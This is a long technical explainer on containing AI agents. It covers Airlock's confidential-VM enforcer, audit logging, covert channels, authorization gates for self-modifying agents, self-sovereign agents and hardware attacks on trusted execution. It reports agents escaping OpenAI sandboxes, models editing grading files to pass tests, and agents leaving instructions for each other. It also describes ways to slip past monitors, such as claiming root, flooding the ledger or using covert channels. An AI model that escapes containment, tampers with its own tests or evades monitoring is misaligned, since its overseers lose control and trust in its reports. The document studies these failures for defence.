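| The host | Its own machine, and the virtual devices that host software operates | The hypervisor or one of those devices |
| A second confidential virtual machine | Its own machine, and two virtual devices that the enforcer operates | The enforcer's own software, the firmware or the processor |

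A hospital with its own server room could get much of this separation by running the enforcer on a second physical computer and connecting the agent's computer only to that one. Airlock is more useful when there is only one computer, such as a laptop, or when the hospital rents a computer it doesn't fully trust.

### OpenShell

Airlock adapts OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running and restricting agents. OpenShell has four parts:

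- **The gateway** is the only part that users deal with. Through it the hospital creates an agent, supplies its policy and credentials, and sends it tasks.
- **The supervisor** checks each network connection against the policy, adds credentials where the agent needs them, opens the real connection and passes the data along.
- **The sandbox** holds the agent and a broker, a small program that intercepts the agent's network calls and sends them to the supervisor. The broker also limits which files the agent can open, using a feature of the Linux kernel called Landlock.
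- **The compute driver** starts the sandbox and the supervisor in separate environments, such as two containers, and blocks every network path out of the sandbox except the one to the supervisor.

Containers on one machine share a kernel, so an agent that controls the kernel can reach the supervisor's container and switch off the broker's interception and the Landlock rules. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends giving the sandbox a kernel separate from the host's where possible.

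### Two machines and two routes out

Abdollahi and colleagues split OpenShell across two confidential virtual machines. The agent machine contains the sandbox, which holds the agent, its tools and any subagents. The Airlock machine contains the gateway, the supervisor and the compute driver.

Both machines rely on Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), a set of processor features that Arm announced in 2021. Firmware called the Realm Management Monitor controls which memory each confidential machine can use. The host still starts the machines and gives them processor time.

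A virtual machine normally reaches disks and networks by writing requests into memory that it shares with the host. Airlock removes this shared memory, using firmware rules from an earlier system described in *Sharing is caring* (2026):

1. Each machine gives the firmware a policy that names the other machine by its measurement. Both policies also forbid the agent machine to share memory with the host.
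2. The firmware checks that the two policies agree and that the measurements are correct.
3. It then gives the two machines a block of memory that nothing else can access, 32 megabytes in the tests. It cuts off any memory that the agent machine was sharing with the host, and blocks further sharing.
4. It adds the accepted policy to the Airlock machine's measurements, so an attestation report shows an outsider that the restrictions are in force.

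The agent machine has only two virtual devices, one for network connections and one for files, and the Airlock machine operates both. An agent with full control of its kernel can send malformed requests to these devices, but it can't open a third route through memory, because the firmware controls the memory and never changes a policy it has accepted.

This arrangement suits an agent that rewrites its own software. The set of components the agent can change, $W$, is everything in the agent machine. It doesn't overlap with $T$, the set the guarantee relies on, which is the processor, the firmware and the Airlock machine. The measurement of the agent machine covers its initial state, such as its kernel and start-up options. The machine loads its other files later through the file device, so the agent can replace its harness and tools without disturbing the firmware's rules. But if the hospital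 installs a new kernel, it also has to update the measurement in the Airlock machine's policy.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a ward display shows a patient's heart scan incorrectly, and the maintenance agent needs the patient's cardiology record to find the fault. The network policy allows read requests to the records server.

1. The agent's program tries to connect to the records server. The broker intercepts the call, and the network device's driver writes it into the shared memory.
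2. The agent machine asks the firmware to notify the Airlock machine, and the firmware does so without going through the host.
3. The supervisor compares the request's destination and type with the network policy, and allows it.
4. A log service in the Airlock machine sends a record of the connection to an external ledger and waits for a signed receipt.
5. The Airlock machine opens the connection through its own network card. The agent's request contains a placeholder instead of a password, and the supervisor replaces it with the real password for cardiology records.
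6. The records server checks the password and returns the record, which the supervisor passes back through the shared memory.
7. The agent saves the record in its working folder. The Airlock machine checks the file's path against the file policy before it writes anything to the disk.

If an agent deletes the broker, it must write its requests into the shared memory some other way, and the supervisor still applies the same checks to them. If the agent tries to contact a website that isn't in the policy, the supervisor refuses the request at step 3.

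Airlock forwards a request for a cancer record because its destination and type are approved, but the records server rejects it because the password gives access only to cardiology records. The hospital needs both checks. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) illustrates this with a gym-booking agent whose permissions specified which service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on.

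Placeholder credentials are also available without special hardware. Willison (2026) describes a commercial product, Deno Sandbox, in which a proxy outside the sandbox replaces placeholders with real credentials in requests to approved addresses. Airlock also protects the program that makes the replacement. In either system, the agent could still obtain the real password if a server repeated the request's contents in its reply, as some do by accident. Like a hardware keystore, a placeholder prevents theft but not misuse, because the supervisor supplies the password for any request that the policy allows.

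If the agent found a way onto the internet that bypassed the Airlock machine, it would have none of the hospital's passwords, but it could still send out any records it had already read.

### File checks outside the agent's kernel

The file policy lists the paths the agent may read or write. OpenShell's broker applies the list inside the agent's kernel, and the Airlock machine applies it again outside. The second check covers every program in the agent machine, including the broker and anything running as root, the administrator account. It also prevents a link in the agent's folder from leading to a file elsewhere on the Airlock machine.

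The checker has different rules for different users, and it identifies the user by a number that the agent's kernel supplies with each request. If the agent is an administrator and controls the kernel, it can supply any number. The hospital's policy for the sandbox's user narrows a base set of rules, but root has its own base rules. So it seems the agent could avoid the narrower policy by claiming to be root, and the hospital should put its firm limits in the base rules for every user.

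The checker sets a program's rights to a file when the program opens it, so a policy change would probably not affect files that are already open. The agent's kernel also keeps copies of recently read files in memory, where the Airlock machine can't control what the agent does with them.

### The audit log

The log service in the Airlock machine records each policy it loads, the decisions on file requests and the destination of each connection. To save space, it combines all the reads and writes of an open file into one record, but records every creation, renaming and deletion separately. Each record contains a hash of the previous one.

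Every two seconds the service sends new records to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft product that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. Even if nothing has happened, the service writes a record every ten seconds so that an investigator can tell an idle agent from a broken log. The log begins with an attestation report from the Airlock machine, which identifies the software that wrote the log.

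An attacker who later breaks into the Airlock machine could add false entries to the ledger but couldn't rewrite earlier ones. They could hide only the last few seconds of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and address look-ups from before the break-in. They couldn't hide earlier encrypted web connections, because each one had to wait for the ledger's receipt.

One smaller gap is that a ledger entry holds at most 8 kilobytes, and the ledger keeps only a count of any records that don't fit. An agent could keep details of its other actions out of the ledger by creating thousands of files at once. This would matter only if an intruder then deleted the full copy of the records in the Airlock machine.

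The log also records little about content. It can show that the agent connected to the mail server, but not what the agent wrote. To find that out, the hospital needs the mail server's own records.

### Speed on substitute hardware

Abdollahi and colleagues compared Airlock with simpler arrangements on a small computer board:

| Measurement | Comparison | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal to the other machine and back | 38.5 microseconds, through the host | 9.9 microseconds |
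| 64-byte message and its echo | 35.3 microseconds, within one machine | 30.9 microseconds |
| 256-kilobyte message and its echo | 171.8 microseconds, within one machine | 374.5 microseconds |
| Average agent task, without the log | 85.7 seconds, within one machine | 91.4 seconds |

Signals are faster because the firmware delivers them directly. Large transfers between the two machines ran at 4.1 to 13.5 gigabits per second, 51–70% slower than between two programs in the same machine. Even the lowest of these speeds is higher than the 2.5 gigabits per second of the board's network card, so the slowdown should rarely affect internet traffic.

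Most file operations slowed only slightly. Small writes that went straight to the disk took 14% longer, the throughput of large writes fell by 10%, and files already in the agent machine's memory opened about as fast as before. When a program wrote small blocks and waited for the disk to confirm that it had stored each one, however, the median delay rose to 2.5 times the original and throughput fell by 35%. Databases often write this way, so a hospital that runs one inside the agent machine would notice the slowdown.

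The researchers ran 12 agent tasks from WildClawBench, a set of tests for personal agents, six times on each system. Local processing took 33% longer with Airlock, but total time rose by only 7% because the agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for a language model on OpenAI's servers. The log added 3.6 seconds, mainly because each new encrypted connection waited about a quarter of a second for the ledger. The researchers did not check whether the agent's answers were correct.

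These figures are approximate because no commercial processor had the necessary Arm features when Abdollahi and colleagues ran their tests. *RealmEye* (2026) also reported in August that none was available. The team checked that Airlock works on QEMU, a program that imitates such a processor, and measured its speed on a board whose chip lacks the features, using software called OpenCCA to imitate them. They expect smaller delays on processors that have the features.

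Airlock's tests covered only how it works and how fast it is, not whether a capable agent could break out of it. The case for its security rests on an analysis of its design.

Moving Airlock to the confidential virtual machines that Intel and AMD sell would require changes to both companies' firmware, and AMD's would be harder to adapt. The enforcer could instead run at a higher privilege level inside the agent's confidential machine, or on a network card with its own processor. Nvidia is promoting the network-card approach under the name Sentry.

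### What Airlock assumes

Airlock's guarantees hold only if the processor and firmware work correctly and the software in the Airlock machine handles everything the agent sends it without error. That software includes a complete Linux kernel. *More Granular, Less Trust* (2026) compares the trusted code in several designs based on CCA. A standard confidential machine relies on about 500,000 lines of code in Arm's most privileged firmware, 33,000 in the Realm Management Monitor and at least 26 million in its operating system.

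Abdollahi and colleagues added about 600 lines to the firmware and about 8,800 lines of programs to the Airlock machine. Engineers could review those additions thoroughly, but nobody could verify the whole kernel as Anderson's third criterion requires. A smaller operating system would help, and one design in the comparison uses one of about 5,000 lines, though it protects containers rather than whole virtual machines.

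The policy also has to be right, and it has to reach the Airlock machine by a route the agent can't use. If the hospital's staff manage Airlock from a workstation that the agent maintains, the agent may be able to change the policy there.

Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the hardware. They also don't promise that the system will stay available, because the host can stop either machine at any time. The host might also restore an old copy of the disk, which would undo later changes to the stored files. The researchers have built a prototype that uses a separate storage system to detect this. They also exclude the misuse of services that the policy allows, so Airlock doesn't stop the agent from e-mailing a patient's record to a billing clerk through the approved mail server.

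Running the model on the hospital's own graphics processor would raise another difficulty. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), CCA by itself protects work on the main processor but not the memory of a separate graphics processor. In the Airlock tests, the model ran on OpenAI's servers, and the agent reached it through the network device like any other website. With a local model, the hospital would have to put the graphics processor behind the Airlock machine or protect a third route out of the agent machine.

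### Covert channels

Butler Lampson pointed out in 1973 that access rules don't necessarily stop a program from leaking data it is allowed to read. The program can send signals through a covert channel, which is something not intended for communication, such as how busy it keeps the processor. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports OpenAI's finding in October 2026 that agents in separate virtual machines could exchange signals through shared hardware.

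Airlock reduces these channels but doesn't remove them. The agent machine shares no memory with the host, and the firmware blocks its direct calls to the host. But the agent machine must still request some information about its virtual devices from the host, and the timing or content of these requests could carry a message. The two machines also compete with other programs for the processor.

A covert channel needs a receiver, such as another program on the same computer that cooperates with the agent. The hospital can remove most possible receivers by giving the agent a computer that nobody else uses, though this doesn't help if the host itself cooperates with the agent.

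Even a slow channel can leak short secrets quickly. At ten bits per second, a 256-bit key would leak in 26 seconds, while a one-megabyte scan would take about nine days. Keeping passwords and keys out of the agent machine is therefore a useful precaution. It doesn't protect them against side channels, through which an agent may learn secrets from another machine's activity without any cooperation. Airlock's guarantees also exclude side channels.

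### Whether isolation is enough

Security specialists and AI safety researchers disagree about what the incidents of 2026 mean for isolation. Green, who examined the question in September, describes himself as mostly a referee, but much of his account supports the view that OpenAI neglected ordinary security. In late May, one of the company's teams noticed an agent using an unapproved message board and did nothing. In July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected machine without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

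The security researcher Thomas Ptacek goes further in a comment that Willison quotes. He believes that an openly available model from 2025, with suitable software, could have made the same kind of escape, and that people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* likewise argues that a properly configured sandbox would have led to a very different result. Its author runs Coder, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

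The same article describes a scale for comparing sandboxes, which scores the strength of each protection from 0 (none) to 4 (structural). A rule that the kernel enforces irreversibly scores 3, but that is too high if the agent controls the kernel, as with the grades in *Ring-0 by Default*.

Many AI safety researchers see the incidents mainly as a failure of alignment, the attempt to make models pursue the goals people intend. According to AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, these researchers expect agents to learn to hide their reasoning and such incidents to become more common and more harmful. The essay takes a middle position, arguing that known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face but that controlling more capable agents is still an unsolved problem.

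Isolated agents can still influence each other. In a passage quoted by Willison, Green describes agents in separate sandboxes that left instructions for each other in a shared store of software packages, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. Green argues that if e-mail or shared documents carried such instructions between people's personal agents, a worm would have everything it needs to spread. Airlock wouldn't prevent this if the policy allowed the agent to read e-mail, because the instructions would arrive by an approved route.

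Airlock might not have prevented the escape from OpenAI's sandbox either. According to Green, the agents' only permitted connection was to a package server, and they got out through flaws in that server. An Airlock policy would have had to allow the same connection, and Airlock's guarantees don't cover misuse of an approved service. Airlock would still have kept the log and any stored credentials out of the agents' reach, and a policy that permitted only downloads might have blocked some of the attack.

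Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Isolation mostly limits the damage, and how much it does so depends on how strict the list of approved services is. OpenAI treats access restrictions as one of three safeguards. The hospital can tighten its restrictions by giving the maintenance agent a read-only copy of approved packages instead of a connection to a package server, and by letting it e-mail only the staff involved in the current repair.

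## Agents that are allowed to change themselves

Attestation works best for software that stays the same, because any change produces a new measurement. But the hospital's maintenance agent has to change as part of its job. It installs updates, repairs its own tools and keeps notes on the faults it has fixed. If the hospital froze the agent's software, the agent would repeat old mistakes and eventually stop working with the systems around it. The hospital therefore needs a way to let the agent improve itself without letting it grant itself new permissions.

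### Skill, software and authority

Suppose the agent learns that ward displays often fail after a certain update. This is a change in its skill. If it then writes a tool to find the affected displays, it changes its software. Neither change gives it the right to publish a production release, which would be a change in its authority.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) argues that good performance is no reason to raise the limit on what an agent may do. An agent that is good at repairing displays may still follow malicious instructions, and it often produces the evidence of its own success, such as test results.

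A change in software can still alter how much authority a task requires. If the agent replaces a local test program with one that reports to an outside website, the same task now sends data out of the hospital. The required authority can also change without any change to the agent, for example when it finishes testing a release and starts publishing it.

Zhang and Zhang propose that the operator fix two things when it grants a permission. One is a list of the changes that the permission survives, such as new notes but not a new model. Any other change suspends the permission. The other is a ceiling $B$, the set of effects the agent may ever have under that permission. If the agent's software proposes a set of active permissions $P_{\text{proposed}}$, an external monitor grants only

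$$P = P_{\text{proposed}} \cap B.$$

Suppose $B$ contains permissions to read cardiology records, e-mail staff and sign test releases. If the agent proposes permissions to read cardiology records and sign production releases, it gets only the first, because the second is not in $B$. A good record in testing can activate more of the permissions in $B$, but only the operator can replace $B$.

The hospital still has to recognise the agent after it has changed. One option, described in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), is to tie the agent's credentials to a hash of its prompt, model, tools and memory, so that any change forces a new authorisation. This would be impractical for an agent that writes new notes every day.

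### Governed individuation

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, identify the agent by its limits instead of its software. Their design has three parts.

The operator first writes down what the agent is for, what it must never do and its ceiling. This document, $S$, stays frozen, and the system computes its hash at every start-up:

$$H = h(S).$$

The agent's identity digest, $H$, doesn't cover its memory, skills, tool versions or weights, so the agent can learn for a year and keep the same digest.

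Next, a gate checks every action the agent proposes. It ignores the name the agent gives the action and works out the effects, such as changing ordinary code, altering a test, reading a secret or editing the policy. In simplified notation, the gate allows an action $\pi$ only if

$$A(\pi) \subseteq L,$$

where $A(\pi)$ is the set of effects the gate expects and $L$ is the set within the ceiling. If the agent describes an edit as "update value" but the edit changes the file that grades its work, the gate classifies it as altering a test and refuses.

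The gate also has to catch actions that are each permitted but harmful in combination, such as reading a secret and then sending a message. It therefore treats the flow of secret data to the outside as an additional effect, which the ceiling can exclude.

The operator can widen the limits only by signing the old digest, the old and new documents, a reason, the time and a single-use number. This produces a new digest. Because the signature covers the old digest, nobody can use that signature to widen another agent's limits. The agent may tighten its own limits without a signature, but exchanging one permission for another counts as widening.

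*ICAN-Deploy* (2026) describes a system for robots and similar machines in which adding a named capability or editing the policy changes the agent's identity hash, but upgrading an existing capability does not. Certificates and audit records therefore remain valid through routine upgrades. But a new version can behave differently under its old name, so people can rely on an unchanged hash only if something still checks what the new version does.

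### How the gate performed

Qin and colleagues gave agents a software project with a faulty file and a failing test. The agents could propose edits to any file, including the one used to grade them, and the system repeatedly sent them messages that the test was still failing. The researchers used two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Without the gate, the Mistral agent tried to edit the grading file in 27% of runs and the Qwen agent in 31%. On each model's hardest task, the agent tried to edit the file in all 12 runs. None of these edits produced a passing result. With the gate, no forbidden edit went through. On one task, the Qwen agent found a legitimate repair in all 12 runs with the gate and in 9 of 12 without it. On the hardest tasks, neither agent found a repair with or without the gate.

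The gate's perfect score here follows from its design, since it blocks any edit to the grading file that it recognises. The researchers therefore also attacked the gate. They chose four forbidden goals, such as reading a secret or altering a log, and disguised each in eight ways, which made 32 attacks:

| What the gate examined | Attacks it wrongly allowed |
|---|---|
| The name or stated purpose of the action | 75% |
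| Certain words in the action | 50% |
| The file the action would reach, worked out beforehand | 25% |
| The file the action actually opened as it ran | 0% |

The result in the final row is encouraging but limited. The same team designed the gate and the attacks. Each gate scored the same on all four goals, so the test effectively covers only eight disguises. When the researchers built the strongest gate, they already knew which disguises had defeated the weaker ones. That gate monitors only files opened within a single process, so it could miss what happens in another program that the agent starts. No other team appears to have published a replication since the paper came out in July 2026.

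The tampering rates may not apply to stronger models. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash had to choose between permitted and forbidden actions, and never chose a forbidden one. But during the OpenAI incidents, much stronger agents broke into other systems to get the answers to a test, so good behaviour in a short experiment doesn't remove the need for a gate.

Qin and colleagues also tried two alternatives to a gate. First, they had models derive a general rule from earlier refusals. On one set of decisions, this reduced the Mistral model's forbidden choices from 86% to 11%, but the model also declined 26% of permitted actions. Second, they tried to detect a replaced model from its answers to 24 questions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave identical answers, so this test would not have revealed a switch between them.

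### An argument that self-change cannot widen authority

The researchers also prove a bound on the gate's failures. In simplified notation, over $n$ checks,

$$\Pr[\text{the agent exceeds its ceiling}] \leq \delta_A(n) + \delta_{\text{impl}} + \delta_{\text{hash}}.$$

The three terms are the probabilities that the gate misjudges an effect, that the agent gets around the gate's software, and that someone defeats the cryptography. The bound doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so even an agent that is completely wrong about its permissions stays within the ceiling if all three are small.

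The proof assumes that the agent's learned components can't write to the frozen document, the operator's signatures or the gate. Because the hospital's agent has administrator rights, the hospital would have to run the gate on its servers or in a separate protected machine. The hospital could also seal the gate's credentials so that only the approved gate can use them.

With the gate out of the agent's reach, the argument runs as follows:

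1. Every effect the agent has on the outside world passes through the gate, which judges it correctly.
2. The gate's rules change only with the operator's signature.
3. The agent cannot obtain that signature.
4. So no change the agent makes to itself can widen its authority.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and it doesn't require the agent to be well-behaved. But each premise is hard to guarantee.

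### Unguarded routes and misjudged effects

An agent that changes its own software may gain new routes to the outside world. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of a browser agent that installs an extension and gains access to the cookies that keep a user logged in. If the gate monitors only the original tools, it won't detect what the extension does.

Even if the gate checks every action, it may wrongly allow or block some. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can always determine from a program's code what the program will do. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) accept this limit in *Governable Individuals* and recommend restricting the agent to actions whose effects a monitor can follow. That would suit an agent that fills in forms, but not the maintenance agent, which has to run arbitrary commands.

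A gate that checks each action as it happens doesn't need to predict what a program will do. It can stop the program at its first forbidden step, but the permitted steps before that have already taken effect. An update might therefore stop halfway and leave a ward display unusable.

The hospital can avoid much of this problem by checking requests when they reach its other systems, since the records server can detect a request for a cancer record without analysing the program that made it.

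### Flaws in the gate and rules that depend on other data

The gate is software, so a flaw in it could let the agent change its rules without a signature. Qin and colleagues measured how often the gate misjudged disguised actions, but not $\delta_{\text{impl}}$, the probability that an agent gets around the gate's software. Keeping the gate small should reduce this probability.

A rule can also become more permissive without being edited. An agent that maintains the staff directory could add a billing clerk to "cardiology staff", or list itself as oncology staff to get a decryption key, without changing the policy's digest. The hospital therefore has to protect every list, clock and label that the gate relies on as carefully as the policy itself.

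### Approvals that an agent can influence

An agent that can persuade the operator to sign a change doesn't have to steal the operator's key. It may write the description of the change, choose the tests and summarise the results. *Governable Individuals* describes the operator's key and attention as the new root of trust. It suggests a simpler approval for routine changes within a range agreed in advance, to keep people from signing out of habit.

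Reviewers also need changes they can understand. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) proposes letting agents in credit departments change only their instructions, their tool-call logic and the way they combine approved components. A reviewer can compare two versions of this text line by line, but comparing two sets of model weights doesn't reveal changes that a person could name. The hospital could apply the same rule by keeping the model's weights where the agent can't edit them.

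Automatic tests can catch many honest mistakes. The runtime in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* keeps a change only if it reduces the failure that prompted it and doesn't make a set of protected cases noticeably worse. Its developers found that changes that helped with one problem often caused others, so the second check affected many decisions. But a deceptive agent could write a change that behaves well in the tests and differently afterwards.

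Having several approvers doesn't help if the agent controls all of them. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) therefore judge whether approvers are independent by who controls them, not by their names. If the maintenance agent starts three subagents and each approves its update, the hospital should count no independent approvals.

The most difficult case is an agent that runs the release process. It could replace a file after a person has approved it, or arrange for the tests to run on a different version. The hospital already needs a separate build machine and signing server for production releases, and it should also divide the agent's self-changes into two groups:

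- **Changes to the agent's notes, tools and harness.** These can take effect automatically after tests, because they don't alter the gate.
- **Changes to the policy, the gate, its data sources or the update process.** These require a person's approval and a signing key that no release pipeline can use.

The rules that divide changes into these groups must belong to the protected group. Otherwise the agent could reclassify a policy change as a routine repair.

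### More skill with the same authority

Even if all the premises hold, the agent can become more dangerous without gaining any authority. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company gives each new model the same task of speeding up a small AI training program. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

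A clumsy agent with permission to e-mail the hospital's staff might send a confusing message, while a more skilful one might use the same permission to persuade the release manager to approve something harmful. The original ceiling may therefore be too high for the improved agent, even though it was reasonable when the hospital set it.

Zhang and Zhang's list of allowed changes helps when an agent improves suddenly. The hospital could suspend the agent's permissions whenever the agent receives a new model, and restore them after testing. Gradual learning is harder to handle because there is no obvious moment to repeat the tests, so the hospital would need to schedule them.

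### Agents that write their own enforcer

The argument also assumes that the gate enforces the rules its operator signed, which is harder to establish if an agent wrote the gate. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, explains why reading the source code isn't enough.

Thompson described a compiler that inserted a back door whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords. Anyone reading that program's source code would find nothing wrong. The compiler could also recognise its own source code and build the same behaviour into every new version of itself, so readers would find nothing wrong in the compiler's source code either.

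If the hospital's agent maintains the compiler, a person could approve correct source code for the gate and still install a faulty gate. Reproducible builds offer some protection. Independent people compile the same source code on separate machines, using a build process designed to produce identical files. A difference between the files would reveal that someone had tampered with one of the machines. But if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted gate.

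Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, proposed a way to check the compiler itself. Suppose the hospital suspects a compiler $C$, which supposedly came from compiling its own source code, and also has an unrelated compiler $T$:

1. It compiles $C$'s source code with $T$ to make a new compiler, $C_1$. The file differs from $C$ because $T$ translates code in its own way, but $C_1$ should behave as the source code describes.
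2. It compiles the same source code again, this time with $C_1$, to make $C_2$.
3. It compares $C_2$ with $C$. If $C$ matches its source code, the two files should be identical.

If $C$ contains a hidden trick and $T$ doesn't contain the same one, the files will differ. The method requires a compiler that always produces the same file from the same source code. It shows only that the compiler matches its source, so someone still has to check that the source is correct.

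AI companies are already close to letting agents change themselves. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. According to Fortune (2026), Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code by January. Claude Code also contains the permission checks that restrict the model, so Claude has probably written some of the software that limits it.

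A Claude-based reviewer reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they are merged. When Anthropic ran the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Human review has become a bottleneck. The author and one of the reviewers are closely related and may have the same blind spots, though none of this is evidence that Claude has sabotaged any code.

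An operator can still use code that an agent wrote if the operator can check the code independently. For a small gate, the agent could supply a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, which states what the gate must do. A simple program from another source could then check the proof. People would need to review the specification more carefully than the code.

Model weights have no comparable check. If one model helps to train the next, no source code fully describes how the new model should behave, so nobody can recompile it and compare. Anthropic thinks the occasional misalignment in today's models could grow as models build their successors.

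### Successors and subagents

An agent that changes itself may also produce several new versions. Zhu and Wang show why approving each one separately isn't enough. If an agent with a budget of 100 units makes two successors and each inherits its permissions, together they can spend 200. If one successor keeps the right to read sensitive data and the other keeps the right to send messages outside, they can cooperate to do something nobody authorised.

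If a subagent receives a token whose permissions it can only narrow, it can't gain a new kind of permission, but it can still use up another copy of the same budget. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the totals in an external ledger. Suppose a hospital lets its agent sign 20 test releases a day, and the agent has signed 8 when it splits into two. The ledger deactivates the original and divides the remaining 12 signatures between the successors, perhaps 7 and 5. It does this in a single step, so a crash can't leave the old and new versions active together.

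If the hospital withdraws a permission from the original agent, every descendant that relies on that permission loses it too, including any that were offline at the time. If the agent returns to an earlier version of its software, the ledger treats it as a new successor and doesn't restore the signatures the agent has already used.

Both implementations of the prototype gave the expected answer in all 32 test cases. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases themselves, and the prototype doesn't verify who is sending a request. The results therefore support the ledger's logic but don't show how well it would resist an attack.

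It would be even better to know in advance whether any series of permitted steps could give a subagent a forbidden right. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved in 1976 that no general method can answer this question. They began with an access table like Anderson's and added commands that change it. For example:

- If agent $a$ created subagent $b$, and $a$ may read file $f$, then give $b$ the right to read $f$.

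Other commands can create new agents and files, or remove rights. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell of the table where it wasn't before. For instance, the operator wants to know whether the right to sign production releases can ever leak to a subagent.

The proof shows that such a table can imitate any computer program. A chain of subagents represents the computer's memory, and each subagent's rights record the contents of one memory cell. The commands carry out the program's steps and create another subagent whenever the program needs more memory. If the program stops, a final command leaks the right. A method that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any program will stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

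This doesn't mean that every permission system is unpredictable. Computer scientists have found several kinds of system in which the question is decidable, meaning that a program can always answer it:

| Restriction | Why the question becomes decidable | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can create agents or files | There are only finitely many possible tables | The number of tables can be enormous |
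| Each command makes only one change | Any leak requires only a limited number of steps | One command can't create a file and also give its creator rights to it |
| Rights spread only by fixed "take" and "grant" rules | A program can follow the connections between agents, in time proportional to their number | The operator can't write its own rules for sharing |

A finite system can still have a very large number of states. With 10 agents, 20 files and 3 kinds of right, the table has 600 yes-or-no entries and $2^{600}$ possible states. Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder showed in 1977 that the "take" and "grant" rules are much easier to analyse.

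Even more simply, the hospital can let subagents receive only rights that their parent already has. Rights to sign production releases then can't leak to any descendant, because the original agent never had them. A gate with a fixed ceiling has the same advantage, since it checks each request as it arrives, without anyone having to predict how permissions might spread. The hospital should avoid giving its agent a general language for writing new permission rules, since that could bring back the problem that Harrison and his colleagues described.

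### Self-sovereign agents

All of these methods assume that an operator holds the signing key and wants to limit the agent. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, consider agents that earn money, pay for their own computers and continue without anyone's involvement. They describe four levels:

1. The agent uses tools, but a person provides its accounts and computing power. That person can stop it by withdrawing them.
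2. The agent controls its own money, usually in a cryptocurrency wallet, and earns at least as much as it spends on models, hosting and other services. A hosting company can still shut it down.
3. The agent can rent new machines and copy itself onto them. It survives if it makes new copies faster than others can remove them.
4. The agent also changes its own strategies, tools and code to cope with new rules or markets.

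Existing agents are only partly self-sovereign. One developer reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Truth Terminal, a chatbot, manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Most such agents depend on a single source of income, usually issuing novelty cryptocurrencies. Qu and colleagues argue that fully self-sovereign agents could exist soon because the necessary components already do. They also acknowledge that no benchmark yet tests whether an agent can support itself for long in a real market, where it would have to deal with identity checks, fraud and changing prices.

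The agents in the OpenAI incidents were not self-sovereign. According to a commentary in Hyperdimensional, they did not copy their weights or try to obtain replacement computing power, so OpenAI could still have stopped them by switching off the machines.

A self-sovereign agent holds its own keys, so it can change its rules without an operator's signature, either by approving the changes itself or by removing the gate from its machines. It can also rent a confidential virtual machine, where the hardware that protects the hospital's data from a cloud company would instead protect the agent's wallet key.

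Other people's systems can still refuse an agent's requests. The hospital's records server will reject the agent if it has no valid token, however many copies of itself it makes. Qu and colleagues suggest that companies watch for unusual patterns in automated rentals of computing power, and that sensitive services check whether a user is a person. They also propose legal powers to freeze an agent's funds. They think these controls would make self-sovereign agents less common but could not prevent them entirely, because an agent can move to another provider or country.

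If anyone makes accelerators with built-in licences, those licences would apply no matter who bought the hardware, though an agent could keep using older chips.

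## How hardware guarantees fail

Several of the hospital's safeguards need a processor that keeps memory private and measures software correctly. In 2025 and 2026, researchers defeated both protections on current servers. Some attacks require a person to open the server, while others require control of the host's software and sometimes also a flaw in the processor's firmware. The software attacks matter more for an agent, because it can't open a server itself.

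### Physical access to the machine

A server keeps most of its data in memory modules outside the processor, and a trusted execution environment encrypts what it stores there. An interposer is a small circuit board fitted between the processor and a memory module to record or change the traffic.

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes two such attacks from autumn 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, which worked on servers with DDR4 memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues then attacked servers with the newer DDR5 memory in *TEE.fail*. In September 2026, *DDRop*, by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, showed that an interposer could interfere with DDR5 memory as well as read it.

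| Attack | Cost of equipment | Products affected | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Protected data, and the ability to alter it |
| WireTap | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Protected data |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Secret keys, including Intel attestation keys |
| DDRop | $159 for parts | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | On TDX, control of protected memory and false measurements; less on AMD |

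Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues show that a hobbyist could build theirs from second-hand parts. They took attestation keys from an Intel machine with the official status "UpToDate", so a hospital that accepted only fully updated machines would still have accepted this one. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they recovered signing keys from a confidential virtual machine despite ciphertext hiding, a feature AMD had added to stop earlier attacks.

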